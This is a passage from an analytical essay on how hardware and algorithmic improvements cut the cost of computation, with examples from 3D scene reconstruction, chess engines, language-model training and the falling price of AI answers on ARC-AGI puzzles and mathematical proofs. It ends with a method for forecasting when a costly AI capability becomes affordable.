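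Instant-NGP still trained faster than a full run of Gaussian splatting, but it had lost its advantage in quality. Kerbl and colleagues found that training it for longer did not bring it up to the best quality on real scenes. A forecaster in 2022 could have correctly concluded from the "15 seconds" figure that reconstruction was solved for a simple object such as a toy bulldozer, but not for a real scene such as a garden.

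The largest gain was in drawing the finished scene. Mip-NeRF 360 drew 0.06 pictures per second and Gaussian splatting drew 134, roughly 2,200 times as many. That gain of about 11 doublings took Gaussian splatting well past the practical threshold for video. But it also used far more memory, storing the average real scene as 734 megabytes of blobs, while Mip-NeRF 360 stored it as an 8.6-megabyte network.

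### One pass through a large network

Instant-NGP and Gaussian splatting both start from scratch on every scene, without using anything learned from other scenes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, trained one large network on many collections of scenes whose geometry was known. Given new photographs, the network estimates the camera positions, the distance to everything in each picture and the positions of points in space in a single pass.

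VGGT took about 0.2 seconds to process ten photographs on an H100. Competing methods that make an initial estimate and then refine it step by step mostly took 7 to 10 seconds, and one took more than 20. All of them ran on the same chip, so the 35- to 50-fold speed-up over the 7-to-10-second methods came entirely from the algorithm. VGGT was also more accurate. It scored 85 out of 100 for camera positions on a set of house videos that none of the methods had trained on, while the best of the slower methods scored 79. Adding a short round of the older step-by-step refinement raised VGGT's score to 93.5 and its time to 1.8 seconds.

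However, VGGT usually outputs geometry, while NeRF produces realistic pictures from new viewpoints. Wang and colleagues adapted VGGT to produce such pictures too, but tested that version on small images of single objects from another collection. NeRF's two days is several hundred thousand times longer than VGGT's 0.2 seconds, but that ratio means very little because the two times are for different tasks.

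Some of the computation has also moved from each reconstruction to training. Training VGGT took 64 A100 chips nine days, or about 50 million chip-seconds. If each later use saves ten seconds, the savings would equal the computation used in training after about five million reconstructions, or somewhat fewer because the saved seconds are on the faster H100. A person reconstructing one room sees an enormous speed-up, but whether total computation falls depends on how many people use the network.

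The time also grows quickly with the number of photographs, because the main part of the network compares every photograph with every other. That part took 0.14 seconds for ten photographs, 3.1 seconds for 100 and 8.75 seconds for 200. At 200 it used about 41 gigabytes of the chip's memory. Producing depth maps adds roughly 0.03 seconds per photograph, or about six seconds for 200.

### The methods of 2026, and what still takes hours

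Most recent work on speed has gone into Gaussian splatting. *3DGS²-TR* (2026) reports that the original version takes 20 to 40 minutes per scene on common test sets. *Faster-GS* (2026) reports training up to five times faster than prior work, and cites an earlier method, DashGaussian, with a figure of 200 seconds in its title. At five times the original speed, a scene would take 4 to 8 minutes.

*SprintGS* (November 2026) builds on FastGS, an already fast method that keeps only the blobs that improve the pictures. It found that FastGS spends 64% of its training time drawing the blobs. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that time would make the whole run at most 2.8 times faster, so *SprintGS* also tries to speed up other parts of the process. Even so, it describes learning a scene as "still far from instantaneous".

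These gains are smaller than those of 2020 to 2023. The easy speed-ups are probably gone, at least for methods that learn each scene separately. The task has also grown, as it did with film frames. *Laplacian Frequency Hierarchies for Efficient 3D Gaussian Splatting Training* (2026) tests at three resolutions up to 4K, which takes more computation. At the lowest resolution, it lists about 18 to 23 minutes per scene for an earlier method, Mini-Splatting. Its own technique reduces the number of blobs active at a time and helps most at the highest resolution.

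The published times usually exclude estimating the camera positions. In the aerial test from the opening section, COLMAP took about 22 minutes to do this for 100 photographs. With real photographs, this can now be the longest step, and learning the scene faster would not shorten it. VGGT can replace this step if its estimates are accurate enough.

Some reconstructions still take hours, including the office that GuidedVD-3DGS reconstructed from six photographs and the final refinement of the LaMAR collection, both described in the opening section. The office had too few photographs and LaMAR has an enormous number, whereas the scenes that now take seconds or minutes have enough photographs of a fairly small place.

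### Why hardware and algorithms do not separate cleanly

Suppose an old algorithm takes 1,000 minutes on an old chip, and a new algorithm takes one minute on a new chip. We also have to run each algorithm on the other chip to measure how much of the speed-up came from each improvement. If the old algorithm takes 100 minutes on the new chip and the new algorithm takes 10 minutes on the old one, hardware contributed a factor of 10 and the algorithm a factor of 100, regardless of which came first.

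But the new algorithm may depend on a feature that the old chip lacks. If it takes 500 minutes on the old chip, the algorithm gives a speed-up of only 2 times there, compared with 100 times on the new chip. The remaining factor of 50 comes from using the two together, and any way of dividing it between the algorithm and the chip is arbitrary.

Instant-NGP's design depends on the chip it runs on. It looks up all points in one grid before moving to the next, so that the table in use fits into the chip's cache, a small and very fast memory. The RTX 3090's cache holds 6 megabytes, and the program slows sharply when the tables exceed that size. Müller and colleagues chose two numbers per table entry partly because the card adds 16-bit numbers much faster in pairs than singly. They also avoided the tree-shaped structures that earlier programs had used to skip empty space, because graphics chips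 are slow at following chains of references from one memory location to the next.

Gaussian splatting relies on the chip even more directly. For every picture, it divides the screen into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, sorts the blobs for the whole picture in one fast parallel operation, and gives each square its own group of processors. Training a large scene could use more than 20 gigabytes of memory. The mainframe that steered the Stanford Cart had about 500 kilobytes. A finished scene takes up roughly 1,500 times that, so the mainframe could not have run this algorithm as published, however long it was given.

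The contributions of hardware and algorithms are fairly easy to separate for NeRF and Instant-NGP, because the V100 was already a modern graphics chip and could run similar code. The factor of 2.4 for hardware is therefore reasonable for those two years. We have no comparable number for the four decades since the Cart, because better chips also made whole families of algorithms worth inventing. Crediting algorithms with all of the speed-up beyond raw chip speed would understate what hardware contributed.

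### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess allows a comparison over a longer period, because old and new programs can play each other. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), LessWrong contributor hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

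The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs. To simulate older computers, hippke limited how many positions it could examine in each game. He ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He then used old speed tests to convert the number of positions into a speed in MIPS, and that speed into the year when such a computer was on sale. He estimates that the computing speeds are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%.

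Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 on a 2019 computer that ran at roughly 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

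hippke concludes that modern programs save two to three orders of magnitude of computation compared with the top programs of the time, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The figures fit together at the 1990s pace of about 70% a year, at which a hundredfold gain takes 8.7 years and a thousandfold gain 13.

This was one of the few hardware overhangs that anyone has measured. It could be measured only afterwards, because no experiment in 1994 could have shown that the missing program existed.

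The saving is smaller on slower machines. The old and new programs performed more similarly on computers of the 386 generation, which preceded the 486. This makes sense, because a clever search has to examine some minimum number of positions before it gains an advantage. hippke kept the memory constant, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. A real 486 with a few megabytes of memory might have played worse than the simulated one.

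Programs based on neural networks did worse in this test. Leela Chess Zero would reach about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish reached that level with about half the computation. Some of the larger networks would not run on the older machines. Neural networks have beaten conventional chess programs on modern hardware, so a ranking of algorithms made on one generation of computers may not hold on another.

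### The shares of hardware and software in chess

Between the experiment's 486 and its 2019 computer, speed rose from 70 to 100,000 MIPS, a factor of about 1,400, or 10.5 doublings. Better software cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, or 6.6 to 10 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounts for roughly 51 to 61% of desktop progress and software for 39 to 49%.

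The split changes if the comparison starts from Deep Blue, which Moravec rated as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. If Stockfish needs only 68 MIPS to play about as well, the saving is a factor of 44,000, or 15.4 doublings, and software's share rises to about 59%. Moravec's figure is only an estimate, however, and by hippke's account Deep Blue used simple algorithms and got its strength from computing power. Starting from it therefore makes the progress in software look larger than starting from a good desktop program of the time would. "About half each" is a fair summary for chess, because a more exact percentage would mostly reflect the choice of starting point.

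Elo points are a poorer basis for such shares. Stockfish gained 550 points between 68 and 100,000 MIPS, an average of 52 per doubling, but the gain may not have been even. An even gain would put 3,000 points at about 500 MIPS. In one place, hippke puts that rating at a few thousand MIPS, and in another at about half the speed of a Pentium 200, which would be much slower. Two people who count points on different parts of this range could get quite different shares from the same experiment.

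These shares also assume that the saving measured at Kasparov's level holds at 3,400 points. Testing this requires running an old program on a new computer. If the saving were the same at every speed, a 1994 program on the 2019 computer would play at roughly 2,900 to 3,050 points, like Stockfish with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing power. If it scored lower, modern programs would be partly adapted to modern hardware, as Instant-NGP is. hippke returned to the subject in July 2021 with *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and, a day later, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which covers this test.

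hippke guessed that future programs would also save two to three orders of magnitude on today's hardware. For chess he expected diminishing returns on very slow machines, and for other problems he called for separate measurements. The caution is sensible. A chess program can trade speed for strength almost continuously, while a program that drives a car has to react in time, and hippke doubts that any algorithm could do that on an Atari.

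### Measured progress in language models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much computation a newer method needs to train a model that performs as well as an older one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

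Forecasts differ widely across that interval. Cutting a computation from eight hours to one minute requires a 480-fold saving, which would take less than four years if the compute needed halved every five months, but more than ten if it halved every 14 months. Epoch AI assumed a threefold yearly gain when calculating its limit on training runs. That gain means halving about every 7.6 months, near the middle of the interval.

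Estimates of this kind attribute to algorithms whatever progress more computation and data don't explain. Earlier estimates implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind that gain. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so the total for small models was under 100.

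Most of the missing gain appeared only in comparisons of models at different sizes. The largest part came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word after another, with the transformer, which can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. When extrapolated to the largest models, the combined gain from the transformer and the other improvements was a factor of 6,930.

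A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that the error of the old method falls as C^(−a) when computation C increases, and that of the new method falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the new method at C, the old one needs computation proportional to C^(b/a), so

saving = k × C^(b/a − 1)

where k is a constant. If b is 20% larger than a, a made-up figure, every thousandfold increase in computation makes the saving four times larger. Nobody has to invent anything in the meantime. A laboratory that trains larger models each year would see its algorithms appear to improve even if it had not changed a line of code.

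A 22,000-fold gain over the 11 years means that the computation needed halved about every 9 months, and a 6,930-fold gain means that it halved about every 10. For small models, the gain was under 100-fold, so each halving took at least 20 months. The nine-month figure, which shortened the eight-hour task's wait for video speed to 11 years, is therefore plausible for the largest training runs. If the task improved like a small model, with the computation halving every 20 months and hardware still doubling every two years, the wait would be about 18 years.

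## From costly first results to cheap use in current AI systems

Faster chips and better algorithms eventually make a capability cheap for everyone. Current AI models often give better answers when someone pays for more inference, so a laboratory that spends thousands of dollars on one question can show a capability well before ordinary users can afford it.

### How more inference buys a better answer

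A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With more tokens, it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. It can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 300 give 95%. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

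Someone then has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. This is easy for a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because a program can check every step, so one success in 300 is enough. Without a checker, the system can return its most common answer, which works if correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ from each other. At a success rate of 1% this will usually fail, since some wrong answer is likely to be more common than the right one. A second model can also judge the attempts, but it may judge them badly.

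In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize foundation test an early version of its reasoning model o3 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computation but took only 11 times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3, because attempts can run in parallel. ARC Prize did not know how o3 chose among its attempts but suspected that a second model guided the search.

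A factor of 172 is 7.4 doublings. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, hardware improvements alone would take more than 12 years to bring 1,024 attempts within the budget of a user who could afford only six.

Extra inference helps only if the model already has some chance of success. ARC Prize argues that GPT-4, which scored near zero, could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computation. McCarthy made the same point about computer vision in 1976, when he asked Moravec to show him one picture processed slowly.

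### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The early model, now known as o3-preview, cost $26 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. For every 100 puzzles, using 1,024 attempts instead of six solved about 12 more and cost an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

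These prices are estimates, because OpenAI never released o3-preview. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar model, and it has switched models twice, which changed the estimates for the same computation. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the first published figure, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* (BusinessGhana) reports that the estimate for the expensive setting then rose from about $3,000 per puzzle to perhaps $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize adopted the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560.

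Later models reached the same scores for far less money. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, gives the results for two Google models from November 2025, although the price for Deep Think is an assumption. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the 2026 result in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
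|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

In 11 months, the cost of scoring about 75% fell 53-fold, and the cost of scoring 87.5% fell about a hundredfold if the presumed price is right. The forum comment compares Gemini 3 Pro with an o3-preview price of $200, from the period of the o1-pro estimate, which would make the first fall 400-fold. Over the same 11 months, hardware that doubles in price-performance every 1.7 years improves only 1.45-fold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling time of about two years for machine-learning chips, which gives a 1.37-fold improvement.

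Gemini 3.1 Pro then beat o3-preview's $4,560 setting at roughly one 8,800th of the price. This means the price halved about 13 times in about 14 months, and better hardware accounts for less than one of those halvings. The cheaper o3-preview setting had to fall to about a fifth of its price to match the $5 that people charged. Hardware improvements alone would have taken four years to achieve this, but within one year Gemini 3 Pro cost a tenth of what a person charged.

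The fall in cost was uneven and involved more than one model. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize later said the preview had run with close to the maximum computation. The Decoder reported that the released o3 scored well below the preview on ARC-AGI-1, so for some months customers could not buy the performance OpenAI had demonstrated.

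A forecaster could easily miss the expensive stage. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which excludes the $456,000 test with 1,024 attempts.

Part of the fall in cost may come from training on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and later developers had even more time to prepare. But training on the original set probably doesn't explain all of the fall, because models also improved on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. The released o3 scored below 3% on it. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, at $0.96 per puzzle, up from 31.1% for its predecessor. However, developers could prepare for the format of this set too.

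### From olympiad problems to research mathematics

Mathematics has a similar history, although time is better documented than cost. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they solved four, enough for a silver medal. DeepMind reported that one solution took minutes and others took up to three days. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each.

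People first translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check proofs. AlphaProof then searched for a proof in Lean step by step. For hard problems, it also generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained itself on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. This computation resembles training, but it must be repeated for each new problem, so it counts as part of the computation used for inference.

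A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad within the students' time limit. It worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model under the same limit.

Going from three days to four and a half hours takes a 16-fold speed-up, or four doublings. At the rate AI chips' price-performance improves, that would take nearly seven years, and twelve months of progress would have cut three days only to about two. However, running time is a poor guide to cost here. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and neither company said how many chips it used. Part of the gain may have come from using more chips, so the comparison shows that the capability met a deadline but not whether it became cheaper.

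By 2026, the informative tests that had published costs used research problems. The non-profit First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty expert reviewers graded the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which First Proof queried directly, solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions therefore cost more than $900 each, compared with about $5 per solution for Astra alone.

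In the previous batch, ProofCouncil solved seven problems at a cost of $3,200. In this batch, Astra alone matched that score at 1/89 of the cost, a drop of about 6.5 halvings. Better hardware would have accounted for only a factor of 1.5, even if the batches had been a full year apart. The comparison is rough, though, because the problems were different and First Proof had begun to deduct points for wrong answers.

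Another entrant spent about $2,000, more than ProofCouncil, and solved none of the problems. It used Kimi K3, a weaker model whose parameters anyone can download, and the reviewers found major errors in every answer.

### The Erdős problems

A result that is still costly comes from Epoch AI. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned these into 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. An AI model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

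Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

That calculation underestimates the cost of the run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software that tracked spending used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the whole run cost about $37,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it cost more than $300.

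They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
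| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Even for a single conjecture, the cost varied almost sixfold between attempts, so the cost of one successful run is an unreliable basis for a forecast.

The formula for repeated attempts assumes the same success rate for every problem, but the rates clearly differ. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time, so repeating those attempts added no new solutions. It failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 others, and its chance of success on many of them may be practically zero at these budgets. Repetition helped only with conjectures that Astra solved on some attempts but not others. The attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with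 about $12,000 per conjecture in the original run if the one at $405 is counted. Adamczewski and Bloom are right that "spending more finds more", but the later solutions cost much more.

Some of the money goes to translating proofs into Lean, not to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. If that result is added to the library, the next proof that needs it will cost less, even if chips and models don't improve.

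Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 previously unsolved conjectures, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. These solutions show more capability than Epoch AI's runs did, but the count doesn't show what they cost. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao had complained that companies announce their successes without their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the computation used.

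Whether $10,000 is too much depends on the buyer. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Such a paper can take a mathematician months, and the salary for that time would usually cost more than $10,000. A student who wants help with a thesis can't afford an average of $10,000 per solution, especially when spending money on most problems on the list produces no solution.

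### How fast prices have fallen

People may have noticed the price drops for the puzzles and the proofs because they were so large. Broader studies estimate yearly price declines ranging from a few per cent to several hundredfold. The estimates differ mostly because researchers hold different things constant.

An early study by Epoch AI, summarised in the organisation's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, tracked the price per token. For several benchmarks, or standard tests, it used the cheapest model that reached a given score. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of about 50-fold. But newer models often write far more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves.

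Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would not choose it. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The evidence is strongest for the science test, GPQA Diamond, which had 138 prices for 93 models, compared with only 21 prices for the programming test.

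To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the researchers attribute a factor of about three a year to algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data. The rest of the price decline came from cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins.

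They also found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. The two results are compatible because an old record score becomes cheap to match, while the new record comes from a larger model that reasons for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending.

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026, with Luke Emberson) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Like Gundlach's group, Roodman and Emberson measured cost per question rather than per token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which was $0.30 a question with o3. GPT-5.6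 Luna later reached that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). Hardware improvements would explain about a 1.8-fold fall in that time.

The fall in this example is much faster than the average it illustrates, since 725-fold in 18 months is about 80-fold a year. The starting date is also doubtful, because Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025 but OpenAI released it on 16 April. The later date would make the fall even faster. They also apply the rate of 13-fold a year to the past five years, but the measurements start in 2023, so the earlier part is an extrapolation, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out.

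The change in the rate matters more for a forecast than the average. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of a record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, which is a slowdown from 75-fold a year to less than fivefold. Epoch AI's researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that a new capability sells at a premium until competitors catch up. Early price cuts would then partly be cuts in profit, which can happen only once. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, so prices could fall faster on popular benchmarks than on work that no test covers.

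Zhu found much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, revised in November 2026, combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of capability estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. An index that follows the price of each existing model fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, since companies seldom change the price of a model once it is on sale. They introduce better models at similar prices. To capture this, Zhu fitted

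log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects form an index of the price of a token from a model of constant capability. The index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

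Zhu's estimate depends heavily on how capability is measured. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that later models had seen the questions in training. Leaving these six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them on the scale. Without the six, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank to about 29%, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

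The result is even less certain for the price of a completed task, which matters most to a user. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needs to finish a fixed set of tests. All twelve intervals for this measure include zero, so the data do not show whether the quality-adjusted price per task rose or fell. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu concludes that these figures cannot be used to test the 13-fold decline that Epoch AI reported, so they do not refute it.

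| What stays constant | Yearly change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, per token | Falls 7% | Zhu |
| Average capability, per token | Falls about 40% | Zhu |
| Average capability, per completed task | Direction unclear | Zhu |
| Score on a test, cheapest model, per question | Falls 13-fold | Roodman |
| Score on a test, most efficient models, per test | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
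| Use of the best model, per test | Rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

A company that builds its product on one model and never switches will see almost none of the price decline. A company that needs a fixed level of quality and tests every new release could cut its costs by 80 or 90% a year, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Someone who always buys the best answer will pay more each year. If a capability already works but costs too much, the price trend for a fixed benchmark score is the best guide to its future cost, provided the buyer is willing to change models.

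Differences in the research question don't fully explain the gap between Zhu's results and those of the other studies. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed capability, much as Epoch AI does. That price fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for those in the top quarter. The periods and thresholds differ, and a model that uses fewer tokens per answer can make a task cheaper even at the same price per token. Still, the contrast is a good reason to treat a 13-fold yearly fall as specific to particular tests.

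### Whether high inference costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that falling prices will keep the newest capabilities affordable. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Ord argues that much of the resulting improvement comes from the model using more inference. Developers can spread the cost of training over all users, but they pay for inference on every task. If each advance needs longer reasoning than the last, new capabilities will arrive at ever higher prices.

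According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning increases the use of inference, but thinks Ord badly underestimates how fast the cost of a given capability then falls. In the post's example, a $50,000 task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. This assumes that costs fall tenfold a year, the top of Denain's range of five- to tenfold. At fivefold, the task would cost $2,000 after two years.

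The two positions are about different costs, and Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for both trends. What divides them is how the trends combine. Suppose that the cost of a record result rises r-fold each year, and that the cost of any given result falls f-fold a year after it first appears. Each year's new capability then takes

log r / log f

years longer than the previous year's to reach the same price. If r is 3 and f is 10, the wait grows by about half a year annually, which is inconvenient but supports Denain. If r is 18 and f is 5, it grows by 1.8 years annually, and Ord's concern is justified. Both pairs lie within the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

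Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether recent progress depends on rising costs. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half its attempts. It counted a success only if the model's cost stayed below a cap, set as a fraction of what a person would charge. It estimated how the success rate and the chance that a successful run falls under the cap each change with task length, then multiplied the two. Horizons still doubled about every three months with caps between a quarter and one thirty-second of the human cost.

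That is strong evidence against the view that AI agents have improved mainly by becoming more expensive. It is weaker evidence about what a user pays, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs twice as much as a single run on average, and someone still has to check which runs succeeded. Checking a Lean proof costs almost nothing, but First Proof needed thirty reviewers for two days to grade ten problems, and cheaper inference does not reduce that cost.

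## Forecasting when a capability becomes cheap enough to spread

With a price trend and the cost of a working demonstration, a forecaster can estimate when ordinary users will be able to afford a capability. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Find the first run that met the standard the user needs, and note its date.
2. Work out what each success cost, including the failed attempts.
3. Decide what the intended user would pay.
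4. Choose a yearly rate of decline, preferably from tasks that resemble this one.
5. Repeat the calculation with the slowest and fastest plausible rates, and give the range.

If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the gap formula becomes

wait = log(cost per success / price the user would pay) / log(f)

Suppose that in January 2027 an AI system turns a patient's complete medical records into a reliable ten-page history. Each history costs $20,000, and clinics would pay $20, so the compute gap is a factor of 1,000.

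| Price trend | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, doubling every two years | 19.9 years | Late 2046 |
| Price falls 5-fold a year | 4.3 years | Spring 2031 |
| Price falls 10-fold a year | 3 years | January 2030 |
| Price falls 50-fold a year | 1.8 years | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of rate matters more than the size of the gap, as it does with hardware doubling times. If each history cost $200,000, the forecast date would move by only one year at the tenfold rate. Choosing a 5-fold rate instead of a 50-fold rate delays the date by two and a half years, and assuming that only hardware improves, instead of a tenfold fall, delays it by 17 years.

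Past cases don't settle which rate to use. The price of beating o3-preview's best score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell almost 9,000-fold in about 14 months, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gap would close in less than a year. Text of GPT-4's quality became cheaper much more slowly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla found the price of such text fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. At that rate, 3.7-fold a year, the medical histories would take 5.3 years. The slower rate is probably closer to the rate for most products, because the puzzle price started from a run that used close to the maximum computation, which left unusually large savings to find.

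The right rate also depends on the capability's age. In Epoch AI's price study, the price decline slowed markedly over the first two years after a record score. A 1,000-fold price gap closes in 1.6 years at the early rate and in 4.5 years at the later rate, which is the better guide for a capability that is already two years old.

Prices could also stop falling so fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also notes that demand for tokens is outgrowing supply. If that continues, prices could stay high even while the cost of producing each answer falls. Developers may also run out of easy savings. If the price of a medical history fell tenfold a year for two years and then only as fast as hardware improves, the last tenfold drop would take 6.6 years, and clinics would get their $20 history in the summer of 2035.

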